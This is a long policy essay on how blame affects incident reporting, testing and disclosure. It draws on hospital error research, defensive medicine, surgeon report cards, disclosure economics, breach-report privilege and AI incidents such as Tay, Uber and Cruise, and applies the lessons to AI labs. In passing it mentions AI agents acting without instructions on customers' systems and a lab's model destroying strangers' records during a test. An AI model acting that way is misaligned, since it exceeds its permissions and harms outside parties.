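In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson, a researcher at Harvard, studied drug errors in hospitals. Her data showed more errors in units with better leadership and teamwork, the opposite of what she had expected. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises her 1996 paper of the same name, in which she tried to explain the result.

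Edmondson studied eight units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential reports from staff. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, depending on the unit. Units whose staff rated their nurse manager more highly tended to have more errors. The rank correlation between the error rate and the manager's coaching score was 0.74, where 1 would mean that both ranked the units in the same order. Differences in how ill the patients were did not explain the pattern.

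Perhaps the better-led units were more willing to reveal errors and did not actually make more of them. Two further results support this. Coaching correlated at 0.79 with errors that the investigators knew about only because staff had volunteered them, but at 0.31, which could be chance, with errors that also turned up in the charts. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, spent time in each of the eight units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. That ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit out of place. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager had made her feel "on trial".

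Edmondson studied only eight units and acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors people detected. The result for the survey item closest to blame, on whether a unit holds mistakes against people, was in the expected direction but too weak to rule out chance. But in four of the six medication-error studies covered by a later paper, *Systematic review: Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes*, better attitudes to safety went with fewer errors. Most of those four relied on nurses' own accounts of how often errors happened, so they have the same problem as Edmondson's study. Both results could be right, since a good manager may reduce the number of errors and increase the share that staff report.

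### What hospital reports leave out

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), from the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services, compared hospitals' incident reports with a count of harm that did not depend on staff reporting it. Inspectors had already identified 293 events in which medical care harmed patients, in a national sample of people on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, who left hospital in October 2008. They then asked the 189 hospitals involved for their own incident reports. Staff had reported 40 of the events, or 14%. Of the 18 most serious, which ended in death or permanent disability, they had reported two.

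Administrators gave these explanations for the other 253 events:

| Administrators' explanation | Share of all 293 events |
|---|---|
| Staff usually report this type of event but did not this time | 25% |
| No perceptible error caused the harm | 12% |
| The harm was an expected outcome or side effect | 12% |
| The harm was small, or staff put it right | 11% |
| The event was not on the hospital's mandatory list | 9% |
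| Such events are frequent | 8% |
| Symptoms appeared after the patient had gone home | 5% |
| The patient had a history of similar events | 4% |
| Staff did not see it as reportable, for no stated reason | 2% |

The administrators whom the inspectors asked did not list fear of blame, but they may not have known about it, because a nurse who keeps quiet out of fear is unlikely to have told an administrator. Still, fear cannot explain why staff didn't report events that they didn't think of as reportable. If the administrators classified the events correctly, fear can explain at most the roughly 29% of unreported events that were of a type staff usually report. The administrators suspected that staff didn't report those because they lacked time or believed a colleague would file the report.

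What staff did report also suggests that habit and training matter a great deal. They reported every fall by a patient, as hospitals had taught them to do, but only one of 17 events related to catheters, a common source of harm. Inspectors interviewed administrators at 34 hospitals, none of which kept a list of everything that staff should report. Of the 40 reports, hospitals investigated 28 and changed a policy or practice after only five, which may have discouraged staff from writing more.

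The harms behind the 14% figure include side effects that good care could not have prevented, so it is not the share of mistakes that hospitals learned about. The figure may also be too low. The inspectors warned that they could have undercounted reports, partly because of concern about confidentiality and liability for releasing them. Blame may therefore have lowered the figure even if it did not affect the nurses.

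A second audit found 299 harmful events among 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018. Hospitals had missed 49% of them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. This figure is not comparable with the earlier 86%, because the new audit also gave hospitals credit for harm that other surveillance systems had caught. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) again gave narrow definitions of harm as a common reason for the gaps. In *Exploring multidimensional determinants of medication error reporting in China*, a recent interview study, one physician said the hospital had no dedicated system for reporting medication errors, only procedures for adverse events.

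A legal duty to report does not by itself end underreporting. US nursing homes failed to report 43% of the falls that put their Medicare residents in hospital with major injuries, according to a September 2025 finding in the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Adverse Events*.

Evidence that fear discourages reporting is easier to find when the hospital decides whether to report than when a nurse does. In 2005 Congress created a system of patient safety organisations, which collect confidential reports from hospitals so that others can learn from them. Twenty years later, HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* found that doubts about the legal protection still made some hospitals reluctant to share their data. An AI lab deciding whether to tell other labs about an incident is in a similar position. The lab's engineers are more like the nurses, and may not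 report something an agent did without instructions because it caused no visible damage or because agents do such things every week.

### Tests that doctors order to protect themselves

American malpractice law punishes negligence erratically. *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice* (Kessler, 1999) cites estimates that only one in 15 patients injured by negligence receives compensation, and that five sixths of the cases that end in compensation show no evidence of negligence. Doctors who know this have reason to expect that a bad result could lead to a claim even if they were careful. Expert witnesses may not help them, given how much the severity of an injury swayed the anaesthesiologists in Caplan's experiment.

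Doctors can respond with defensive medicine. They can order tests and procedures that the patient hardly needs, so that nobody can accuse them later of missing something, or they can avoid risky patients and operations. In May 2003 David Studdert and colleagues at Harvard asked Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties with a high risk of lawsuits whether they did either. Of the 824 who replied, 93% said they practised defensive medicine, and 92% said they ordered additional tests, procedures or referrals (Pew Charitable Trusts, *Two JAMA Studies Indicate Malpractice System May Hurt Americans' Access*, 2005; Fox News, *Doctors' Malpractice Fears Hurt Health Care*).

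These numbers show that the practice was widespread but not how often it happened. A doctor who ordered one needless scan a year could truthfully be among the 93%. Pennsylvania was also in an insurance crisis. Several large insurers had left the state, premiums had risen sharply, and doctors who wanted legal limits on lawsuits had a motive to say that lawsuits were distorting their work. Even an honest doctor may not know which tests he or she would have ordered if there were no risk of being sued.

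A better approach is to watch what doctors do when the legal risk changes. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) compared trends in American states that had limited malpractice claims in the 1980s with trends in states that had not. It covered essentially all elderly Medicare patients treated in hospital for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. Direct limits, such as a cap on damages, reduced hospital spending by 5% to 9%. Deaths and serious complications hardly changed, which suggests that much of the extra care had protected doctors more than patients.

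The weakness of this method is that states with new limits may have differed from the others in ways that also affected spending. Cato Institute's *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine, Revisited* describes a re-analysis that found a similar fall with similar statistical controls but almost none with more. The same researchers studied nine states that introduced caps between 2002 and 2005, and found no significant change in hospital spending but a 4% to 5% rise in Medicare spending on doctors' services. Lower legal risk may have made doctors more willing to take on risky procedures, or it may have removed a check on procedures that paid well, but the data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

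The US military offers a cleaner comparison. Soldiers and others on active duty cannot sue over treatment in a military hospital, but their families and retired personnel can, and everybody can sue over treatment in a civilian one. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these rules to estimate the effect of immunity. In simplified form, if *A* is the average care given to active-duty patients and *F* the average given to families and retirees, the effect is

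(*A* on base − *A* off base) − (*F* on base − *F* off base).

Military hospitals may treat all patients more sparingly than civilian hospitals do. To isolate the effect of immunity from lawsuits, Frakes and Gruber subtracted the difference between the two kinds of hospital among patients who can sue in both. They also studied what happened when base hospitals closed and active-duty patients had to go where they could sue. In both analyses, immunity reduced inpatient spending by about 5%. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) adds that patients who could not sue received 22% less diagnostic testing, and that the data covered nearly 12 million people over ten years. Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to patients.

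Both studies are stronger evidence than the survey because they measure treatment instead of opinion and have a comparison group. The military study is stronger, since its comparison does not depend on which states chose to change their laws. But military doctors are more often on a salary and soldiers are healthier than most patients, so the 5% figure may not apply elsewhere. Frakes and Gruber call their evidence "suggestive".

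Frakes and Gruber (2021), in *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices*, used the same military rules and found the opposite effect in childbirth, concluding that immunity led to more caesareans and more intensive treatment. Fear of blame had apparently made those doctors do less. So blame does not consistently lead to either excess caution or excess activity. A lab under threat might add safety checks to help defend itself in court, and also drop tests that could count against it there.

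Extra care may well protect the doctor. *Defensive Medicine: A Case and Review of Its Status and Possible Solutions* cites research in which doctors with high hospital costs faced a 0.3% risk of a claim each year, compared with 1.5% for those with costs about half as high. The two groups may have treated different patients, but a doctor who sees such numbers has little reason to spend less. Most estimates in the review put the cost of defensive medicine at under 3% of US health spending, which is a lot of money but far less than a survey result of 93% might suggest.

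### Surgeons who chose healthier patients

Nobody keeps a record of the operations surgeons decide not to offer, but economists found a way to detect them after New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass patients. New York published rates for named hospitals from December 1990 and for named surgeons from 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992.

To make comparisons fair, the states adjusted death rates for how ill the patients were. Surgeons were still tempted to avoid high-risk patients, because they can see signs of danger that the states' databases don't record. Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 patients with a 2% risk of death and 10 with a 20% risk, and all 100 look alike in the database. The expected death rate is 3.8%. If the surgeon turns away half of the high-risk patients, it falls to 2.9% without any improvement in the surgery. Even if the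 adjustment were perfectly fair on average, a cautious surgeon would worry about chance, because a few unlucky deaths could harm a reputation much more than a few unexpected survivals would help it.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) used Medicare records to compare the two states with the rest of the country from 1987 to 1994. It measured how ill bypass patients were by how much hospital care each had needed in the year before. By this measure, bypass patients in the two states became 2.4% to 5.3% less ill relative to patients elsewhere once the report cards appeared. Heart attack patients in the same states showed no such change. Most bypass operations are planned, so hospitals can be selective about whom they treat, but they have little choice about admitting heart attack patients, who need emergency care. In an earlier survey cited in the paper, 63%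 of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards.

To see how selection affected patients, the researchers followed everyone who had a heart attack, including those who never had an operation. Among patients who had been in hospital the year before, the rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points from a base of 9.4%, and more had another heart attack. One version of the analysis also found more deaths in this group. Healthier patients had more bypass operations but did not measurably benefit.

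Yet when Dranove and colleagues looked only at patients who had bypass surgery, they found that the death rate fell by about one percentage point. Earlier researchers had looked at the same group and credited the report cards with a dramatic improvement in care, but much of the apparent gain came from changes in who had the operation. An AI lab could improve its record in the same way if it stopped running its hardest tests on new models. It would have fewer incidents to report, but it would also know less about what its models might do when customers use them.

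The study covers only two states and a few years, and the researchers caution that the long-run benefits could be large. When they allowed for the possibility that treatment in the two states was already changing differently than elsewhere, the changes in treatment largely disappeared, but the worse outcomes remained. One benefit of the report cards was that more of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which the researchers used as a stand-in for high quality.

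Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) reviewed this research and a later study, and concluded that only public report cards improve quality and affect which patients surgeons take. On that evidence, a lab that reported its incidents confidentially to a regulator would have less reason to avoid difficult tests, but also less reason to improve.

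### Admitting the error and paying for it

Hospitals have tried to reduce the penalty for openness without waiting for a change in the law. Before 2001 the University of Michigan Health System passed claims to a defence lawyer, as was usual. In July 2001 it began to investigate each claim itself. It admitted fault and offered compensation if it found an error; otherwise it explained its reasoning to the patient and fought the claim if necessary. By 2003 it was also looking for injuries that had not led to a claim and using what it learned to make care safer.

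In principle, this means hospitals are judged by their conduct rather than by outcomes, since they pay for errors and not for bad results alone. But patients have to trust the hospital's own assessment of whether it made an error, though they can still sue if they are unconvinced.

Many lawyers would have expected admissions of fault to attract claims. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation*, counted 1,131 claims from 1995 to 2007 and found that the rate had fallen:

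| | Before the programme | After full introduction |
|---|---|---|
| New claims a month per 100,000 patient visits and stays | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits a month per 100,000 patient visits and stays | 2.13 | 0.75 |

The average cost of a lawsuit fell from about $406,000 to $228,000, and the typical claim took a little under a year to settle, down from about 16 months. The rate of claims had been steady before July 2001 and fell afterwards. However, malpractice claims were also declining across Michigan in the later years, and Kachalia and colleagues had no comparison hospital. They conclude only that a hospital can admit its errors without increasing its claims and costs, but even that contradicts a common argument for silence.

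The study did not measure whether staff reported more errors to the hospital, or whether injured patients got what they deserved. The number of patients who received compensation fell from about 53 a year to 32, which could mean that there were fewer injuries or that the hospital had become better at refusing claims. Michigan also had advantages that many hospitals lack. It employed its doctors and owned its insurer, and settlements were generally in the hospital's name, so a doctor who admitted a mistake rarely ended up in the national database of malpractice payments. A doctor with a separate insurer and a personal record to protect would risk more by admitting a mistake.

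AHRQ PSNet's *Liability claims and costs before and after implementation* (2011), a US government agency's note on the Michigan study, observes that doctors choose their words carefully when they tell patients about an error, largely because they fear lawsuits. This caution is the spoken equivalent of defensive documentation. To encourage doctors to speak more plainly, 38 states passed apology laws, which stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice trial. Legislators also hoped that patients who received an apology would be less inclined to sue.

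The apology laws seem to have failed. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) found that they had no substantial effect on claims against doctors who regularly perform surgery. For other doctors, they increased both the probability of a lawsuit and the average payment. McMichael and colleagues think this is because a patient whose operation goes wrong is likely to suspect the surgeon anyway, while a patient with a missed diagnosis may learn of the mistake only from the apology. Even though the apology can't be used in court, a lawyer can then look for other evidence of the same error.

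An apology law is therefore much weaker than the FAA's waiver, under which a pilot escapes the penalty even if the regulator learns of the violation from someone else. It is also weaker than Michigan's programme, which came with an investigation and money. A safe harbour that only kept AI labs' incident reports out of court could fail for the same reason, because victims who learned of an incident from the report could still sue over the incident.

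### Prosecutions and the case for some blame

Neither compensation nor an apology law protects a doctor or nurse from criminal prosecution. In 2015 an English jury convicted Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician, of gross negligence manslaughter over the death of a six-year-old boy, Jack Adcock, at Leicester Royal Infirmary in 2011. The High Court had her struck off the medical register in January 2018, and the Court of Appeal reversed that decision in August. British trainees have to write reflections on their own mistakes, and many feared that prosecutors would now use them. RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, promptly admitted giving a patient a fatal dose of the wrong drug in 2017, but a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide in 2022.

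Professional bodies warned after both cases that colleagues would start to hide their errors. The warnings are plausible, given how Dutch controllers reacted to the Amsterdam prosecution, but they are predictions. Testing them would require comparing reports before and after each verdict with an independent count of harm over the same period. The inspector general's audits cannot provide this test for Vaught, because they cover patients who left hospital in 2008 and 2018, years before her conviction. The evidence on ordinary workplace punishment is somewhat better. AHRQ PSNet's *Do leadership style, unit climate, and safety climate contribute to safe medication* (2017) describes a survey in which nurses who thought their hospital responded to errors without punishment were more willing to report them. But nurses who say they are willing to report errors may not do so, and a nurse who likes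 her employer may give favourable answers to both questions.

Some people who had argued for less blame came to think that hospitals had taken the idea too far. In a 2009 article, *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety*, Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, two prominent American specialists in patient safety, agreed that most errors are honest slips by competent people, and that punishing those people is useless. But they objected that doctors who knowingly ignored simple safety rules, such as washing their hands between patients, suffered no consequences. They argued that once a hospital has taught a rule and made it easy to follow, it should penalise people who keep breaking it.

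The proposal to penalise doctors who repeatedly skip hand washing fits a just culture, which never protected recklessness. It also avoids outcome bias, because a doctor would face the same penalty whether or not a patient caught an infection. But the hospital has to find out who is skipping hand washing, which it can do by putting an observer on the ward. To penalise a careless AI lab before anything goes wrong, a regulator would similarly need to observe how the lab runs its tests.

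## Why companies stay silent, avoid testing or leave reports unwritten: research from the 1980s to the 2020s

Most people outside an AI lab cannot see how it runs its tests, so they depend on what the lab chooses to tell them. The earlier calculation for Lab B assumed that silence hurts a lab only if somebody discovers the incident. In 1981 two economists argued that silence should hurt a company even if nobody discovers anything, because people ought to treat silence as bad news.

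### Reading silence as bad news

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller who knows how many apples, from zero to 100, are in each box he sells. He is not allowed to lie, but he can be vague or say nothing. A buyer who hears that a box holds at least six apples should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume that the box is empty. Hiding the number therefore gains the seller nothing, and he discloses it even when it is low.

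*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can withhold any of them but cannot falsify them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that whatever the salesman leaves out is unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. In a second version, the buyer has time for only a few pieces of data. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A lab deciding which test results to put in a system card is in a similar position, though its readers may be less suspicious than Milgrom's buyer.

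Grossman asked what laws that compel disclosure add to laws against lying. If his argument held for AI, disclosure laws would add little. Customers would assume that a lab that disclosed nothing about incidents had the worst possible record, so every lab with a better record would publish it. But the argument holds only if buyers know that the seller has the information and can easily check the seller's claim after the sale, as they can by counting apples. A lab's claim that its agents caused no incidents last year is much harder to check.

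Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed what happens without that last condition. He asked why managers withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price but not change the company's later earnings. One reason is that investors cannot tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news.

Silence can protect a company when outsiders don't know whether it has tested its model. Suppose 100 labs have each released a model, and the expected harm from each model ranges evenly from zero to $12 million. Seventy-five labs have tested their models and know the figure. The other 25 have not, and outsiders can't tell which labs those are. The 50 tested labs with figures below $8 million publish them, and the 25 with higher figures, which average $10 million, stay silent. Outsiders therefore see 50 silent labs. Half are hiding figures that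 average $10 million, and the other half don't know their figures, which average $6 million, so the best guess for any silent lab is $8 million. A lab whose figure is $11 million looks safer if it stays silent, and a lab whose figure is $7 million looks safer if it publishes, so no tested lab has a reason to change.

If 96 of the 100 labs had tested, 80 would publish, and outsiders would expect $10 million of harm from the 20 that did not. Knowing that a lab had run a test would therefore help outsiders even if they never saw the result, because they could infer more from its silence. After an incident, such as an agent doing something uninstructed on a customer's system, outsiders seldom know whether a silent lab noticed and kept quiet or never noticed.

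In *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, Jung and Kwon (1988) consider a case in which investors learn of bad news from another source and managers then release details showing that things are not as bad as investors feared. The release reveals that the managers had been withholding information. A lab would reveal the same if it published a finished investigation within hours of a customer's complaint.

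### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

If a government makes companies disclose every risk they know about, a company can comply by not finding out what the risks are. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled companies that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. They found that compulsory disclosure makes that knowledge worth less to a company, unless the law makes the company pay for all the harm its products cause.

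The 100 labs can illustrate why. Suppose every million dollars of harm that customers expect from a model costs its lab a million in lost sales. If disclosure is voluntary, a lab that has not tested loses $8 million, because customers suspect it of hiding something. A lab that tests has a two-thirds chance of finding a harm figure low enough to publish, and those figures average $4 million. Otherwise it stays silent and loses $8 million. Its average loss is about $5.3 million, so it would pay up to $2.7 million for the test. Under compulsory disclosure, customers know that a silent lab has not tested, so they expect the overall average of $6 million in harm. A lab that tests must publish whatever it finds and also loses $6 million on average, so the test is worth nothing to it.

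In the full model, companies still have some reason to test when disclosure is mandatory, because they can adjust their prices to what they learn. But they have less reason to test than when disclosure is voluntary, and perhaps less than the public would want. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the company gains only half of what the information is worth to society.

Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition that determines whether voluntary or compulsory disclosure is better. Customers see all the results under a compulsory rule but only the good ones under a voluntary rule, so the answer depends on how many extra tests companies would run if disclosure were voluntary. They also pointed out that the problem would disappear if the government could require companies to run the right tests as well as disclose the results. American regulators do require some tests. Bicycle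 makers, for instance, must test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Regulators know too little to specify every test worth running, which is likely to be a worse problem with new AI models than with bicycles.

In this model, a test only helps customers decide what to buy. An AI lab that finds a fault can often fix it before anyone is hurt, so a decision not to test does more harm than it would in the model.

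### The cost of finding a fault

Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of a serious fault. If the lab releases it untested, a fault causes harm 20% of the time, and the harm costs the lab $30 million in compensation, lost customers and blame. The expected cost of not testing, in millions of dollars, is

0.10 × 0.20 × 30 = 0.6.

A test costs 0.3 and lets the lab find and fix any fault. But finding a fault can also bring blame, as Meta discovered when critics used its own internal research against it. Let *B* be the cost of that blame. The lab pays it only if there is a fault to find, so the expected cost of testing is 0.3 + 0.1*B*. A lab that looks only at these costs will test if

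0.3 + 0.1*B* < 0.6,

which means that *B* must be below 3. Blame costing the lab $4 million would stop a test that costs half as much as the harm it prevents.

Some tests are risky in themselves, like the one in which Lab B's model destroyed strangers' records. If the test has a 1% chance of causing outside harm that costs the lab 20, its expected cost rises by 0.2. Doubling the cost of harm from an untested model has the opposite effect:

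| Situation | Expected cost without a test | Expected cost with a test | The lab tests if *B* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe test | 0.6 | 0.3 + 0.1*B* | 3 |
| Test with a 1% risk of outside harm costing 20 | 0.6 | 0.5 + 0.1*B* | 1 |
| Safe test, harm from an untested model costs 60 | 1.2 | 0.3 + 0.1*B* | 9 |
| Risky test, harm from an untested model costs 60 | 1.2 | 0.5 + 0.1*B* | 7 |

People can get this lab to test more either by blaming it less for what it finds, which is the aim of current safe harbour proposals, or by blaming it more when it did not test and someone got hurt.

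So outcome-driven blame does not always discourage testing. Suppose the public became twice as harsh about all harm, so that an accident in the risky test cost the lab 40 and harm from an untested model cost it 60. The lab would then test if *B* were below 5, compared with 1 before. Harsher blame for harm favours any test that prevents more harm than it causes, provided that people are equally harsh about both kinds. They may not be, because everyone can see which decision led to the damage when a test goes wrong, but outsiders may never learn that a test would have caught the fault in an untested model. If they traced only half of the harms from untested models to the lab, the expected cost of not testing would fall to 0.3. Even the safe test would then save the lab nothing, however forgiving people were about its findings.

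With the same numbers, a duty to disclose can discourage testing. A lab faces the blame *B* only if other people learn of the fault. Suppose *B* is 8, but a fault that the lab finds and quietly fixes has a one in four chance of leaking. Leaving aside any extra blame for concealment, the expected blame is 2, which is below the limit of 3, so the lab runs the safe test. If a new law made the lab publish every fault, it would face the full 8 and stop testing. To prevent this, the law would need to be combined with less blame for faults that labs find, a requirement to test, or a heavier penalty for harm from untested models.

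Polinsky and Shavell found that the effect of compulsory disclosure on testing depends on the liability rule. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care does not have to pay for harm. Its customers bear the losses and want to know the risk, so compulsory disclosure discourages testing. Under strict liability, the company pays however careful it was. Customers can count on compensation and don't need to know the risk, so the company has the same incentive to investigate whether or not it must publish. Strict liability is a legal form of outcome-driven blame, yet in this model it removes the conflict between testing and disclosure. The result depends on full compensation, which is doubtful if the harm is larger than the lab can pay for or the victims cannot prove what caused it.

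### Privilege and discovery

Blaming a company for a fault it knew about often depends on a document that proves it knew. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery, so a frank report on an incident can end up with the victims' lawyers.

Two legal rules let a company refuse to disclose some communications and documents. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to give or obtain legal advice, including those with outside experts whose help the lawyers need to advise. Work-product immunity protects material that lawyers and their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Neither rule is meant to protect a report the company would have commissioned anyway to run its business, and privilege does not cover the underlying facts.

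Investigations usually serve both legal and business purposes, and judges have to decide which was the main one. In 2019 the bank Capital One discovered that someone had stolen the personal data of 100 million customers. It hired a law firm the next day, and together they hired the security company Mandiant to investigate under the lawyers' direction. Mandiant wrote a report on how the theft had happened, which defences had failed and what the bank should change. When customers sued, a federal court ordered the bank in 2020 to hand over the report, because the bank had not shown that the report would have been different without a lawsuit. The court also noted that Mandiant had been on a retainer before the theft, and that technical staff and managers had received copies of the report. A company that shares a report with the engineers who could act on it thus weakens its claim to keep the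 report from the people suing it.

### What lawyers advise after a data breach

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, studied how such rulings affect investigations. Between 2020 and 2022 they held 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others who deal with computer security breaches. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half said they normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to record "all the screw ups".

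Several lawyers cited the Capital One ruling as a reason for not producing written reports. One said that about 75% of their cases had produced written reports before the ruling, and that at least 75% now did not.

Almost all the lawyers who allowed a report helped to shape it. One told investigators to use no adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator remembered arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want the report to describe a particular server as vulnerable. Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. If investigators propose nine improvements and the company makes three, a later victim can point to the other six. These accounts come from people who practise defensive documentation, so they are better evidence of it than vague wording in a published report.

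The lawyers' advice also leaves companies with the least detailed records of the incidents they could learn most from. Lawyers were more willing to commission a report if the company's defences had been good, and one wanted a full report only when the breach had affected nobody. Another said findings were sometimes "just so bad that you don't want to reduce that to writing".

Many lawyers thought that spoken advice was enough. Investigators disagreed, and one cited a list of 7,000 network addresses to block, which is too long to read aloud. Spoken advice is also lost when staff leave, and those who remain find it harder to get money for repairs without a document to show their managers. To strengthen the claim to privilege, some lawyers hired investigators who had never worked with the company and so did not know its systems. Lawyers also routinely refused to give documents to insurers and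 regulators, because sharing a privileged document with outsiders can end the privilege.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common these practices are or what causes them. Because people were uncomfortable being recorded, the researchers relied on a note-taker and later sent participants a summary to check. They did not interview companies' own general counsel, who might have explained why clients accept the advice. Their account of what changed after the Capital One ruling relies on interviewees' memories. Fear of lawsuits may not be the whole explanation, since most breaches never lead to one. The firms keenest on secrecy were those that handle large numbers of small breaches for insurers, and emphasizing privilege helps them stay in charge of the work. Investigators have interests of their own, and some lawyers dismissed their recommendations as advertising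 for further services.

The interviews give less support to the idea that blame prevents testing. Courts rarely treat the security tests that companies run before a breach as privileged, so fear of discovery should deter those tests most. Yet most participants thought that companies ran them anyway, because the security benefits outweighed the legal risk. One lawyer thought it very unlikely that a test would identify the weakness that later caused a breach. In the terms of the worked example, the expected blame was small compared with the harm that testing could prevent. Some lawyers worried that the lack of privilege discouraged clients from testing thoroughly. Others toned down the results, and one had told investigators to leave an alarming assessment as a draft. Ordinary security tests are also unlikely to hurt strangers, so we can learn little from this evidence about riskier experiments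 with AI agents.

### Repairs that cannot prove fault

Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, an accident victim cannot use a company's later repairs, new safety devices or changed policies to argue that the company was at fault. Without the rule, a company that fixed a dangerous staircase would be creating evidence for the person suing over a fall on it. The rule also guards against hindsight bias, since a precaution tends to look obvious once somebody has taken it.

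Unlike a doctor's apology, a repair doesn't tell victims about a mistake they had not noticed. But the rule covers measures a company takes and may not cover those it only considers in a written report, so the six improvements the company did not make could still be used against it.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose a similar rule for breach responses and a new privilege for post-breach investigations. The privilege would apply whether or not a lawyer was involved, and a company would keep it after sharing a report with insurers or regulators. Federal laws of 2015 and 2022 already let companies report some breaches to the government without losing privilege, but those laws do not stop victims from obtaining the same information in other lawsuits.

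Two earlier proposals would also have protected tests run before a breach. Schwarcz and colleagues reject this protection, partly because they found little sign that companies were avoiding such tests. They also argue that victims and regulators need the results to show that a company was careless, and for the same reason they would make companies disclose more raw evidence, such as server logs. An AI lab under similar rules would have to hand over the records of what its agent did, but could keep its own analysis of them out of court.

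## AI incidents from 2016 to 2024: withdrawn chatbots, driverless cars and public databases

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot, and withdrew it after it posted racist, sexist and antisemitic comments during its first 24 hours. Meta withdrew its language model Galactica in 2022. Both failures happened in public, so the companies could decide only how much to explain, not whether to disclose them.

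A Microsoft vice-president wrote in a blog post that the company had tried its chatbot Tay in user studies, and that Twitter was the "logical place" to reach a massive group of users next. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) object that although moving from a small trial to a larger one is reasonable, a massive one isn't the obvious next step. They add that Microsoft promised to learn from the failure without saying what it had learned.

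There is little evidence on whether such embarrassments made companies more cautious about later releases. Companies apparently tried to prevent offensive output. Google's chatbot Gemini later produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis, possibly because Google had overcorrected for bias. But a company can restrict what a chatbot says and release it just as quickly. To measure caution, a researcher would need to know how long companies tested their models before and after Tay, and which models they never released.

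### The death in Tempe

More is known about driverless car crashes, because they happen on public roads and several authorities may investigate. In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, became the first self-driving car to kill a pedestrian. Investigators found fault with the company, but prosecutors charged the safety driver, whose job was to take over if the system failed.

The investigators' public reports were so detailed that a later study could draw 24 sources of risk from them, including organisational and cultural ones. Richards and colleagues call this unusual, since most AI incidents never get a public investigation. They also cite research finding that people typically blame the human operator after such crashes, even if the operator had little control over the car.

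Blaming the operator gives the company less to fear and its employees more. An employee who remembers the Tennessee nurse's conviction may decide it is safer to say nothing. In Tempe, though, nobody could have hidden the death, and other developers could learn from the public reports whether or not Uber chose to explain it.

### What Cruise told people after its crash

Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman on a pedestrian crossing, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She suffered serious injuries.

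Most of what outsiders know about the next three weeks comes from a report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and later filed with a state regulator (Cruise, 2024). The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents.

The first news stories blamed Cruise and left out the other driver, whom the police later considered most at fault. Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had a 14-second video showing what the other driver had done, and its executives tried to correct the story. One wrote that the company was "under siege". Cruise showed journalists a version of the video that ended just before its own car hit the woman. Its press staff, who did not yet know that the car had dragged her, also drafted a talking point saying that it had stopped immediately after the impact.

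An engineer told colleagues about it at 3:45 a.m., and at 6:28 a.m. they received a 45-second video that showed it. More than 100 employees had been told by the time Cruise met regulators later that day. Cruise still did not correct what it had told the press. For officials, its staff planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", with these results:

- **The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)**, the federal regulator of car safety, did not see the end of the video because of a bad connection and because the presenter paused it at the moment of impact. Nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise sent the full video a few hours later, but left the dragging out of its written report that afternoon and out of an update the following week.
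- **The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV)**, which issues permits for driverless cars, said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff present remembered playing the full video over a faulty connection, and a check of the presenter's computer could not settle the matter. Again nobody mentioned the dragging. The DMV received the full video on 13 October.
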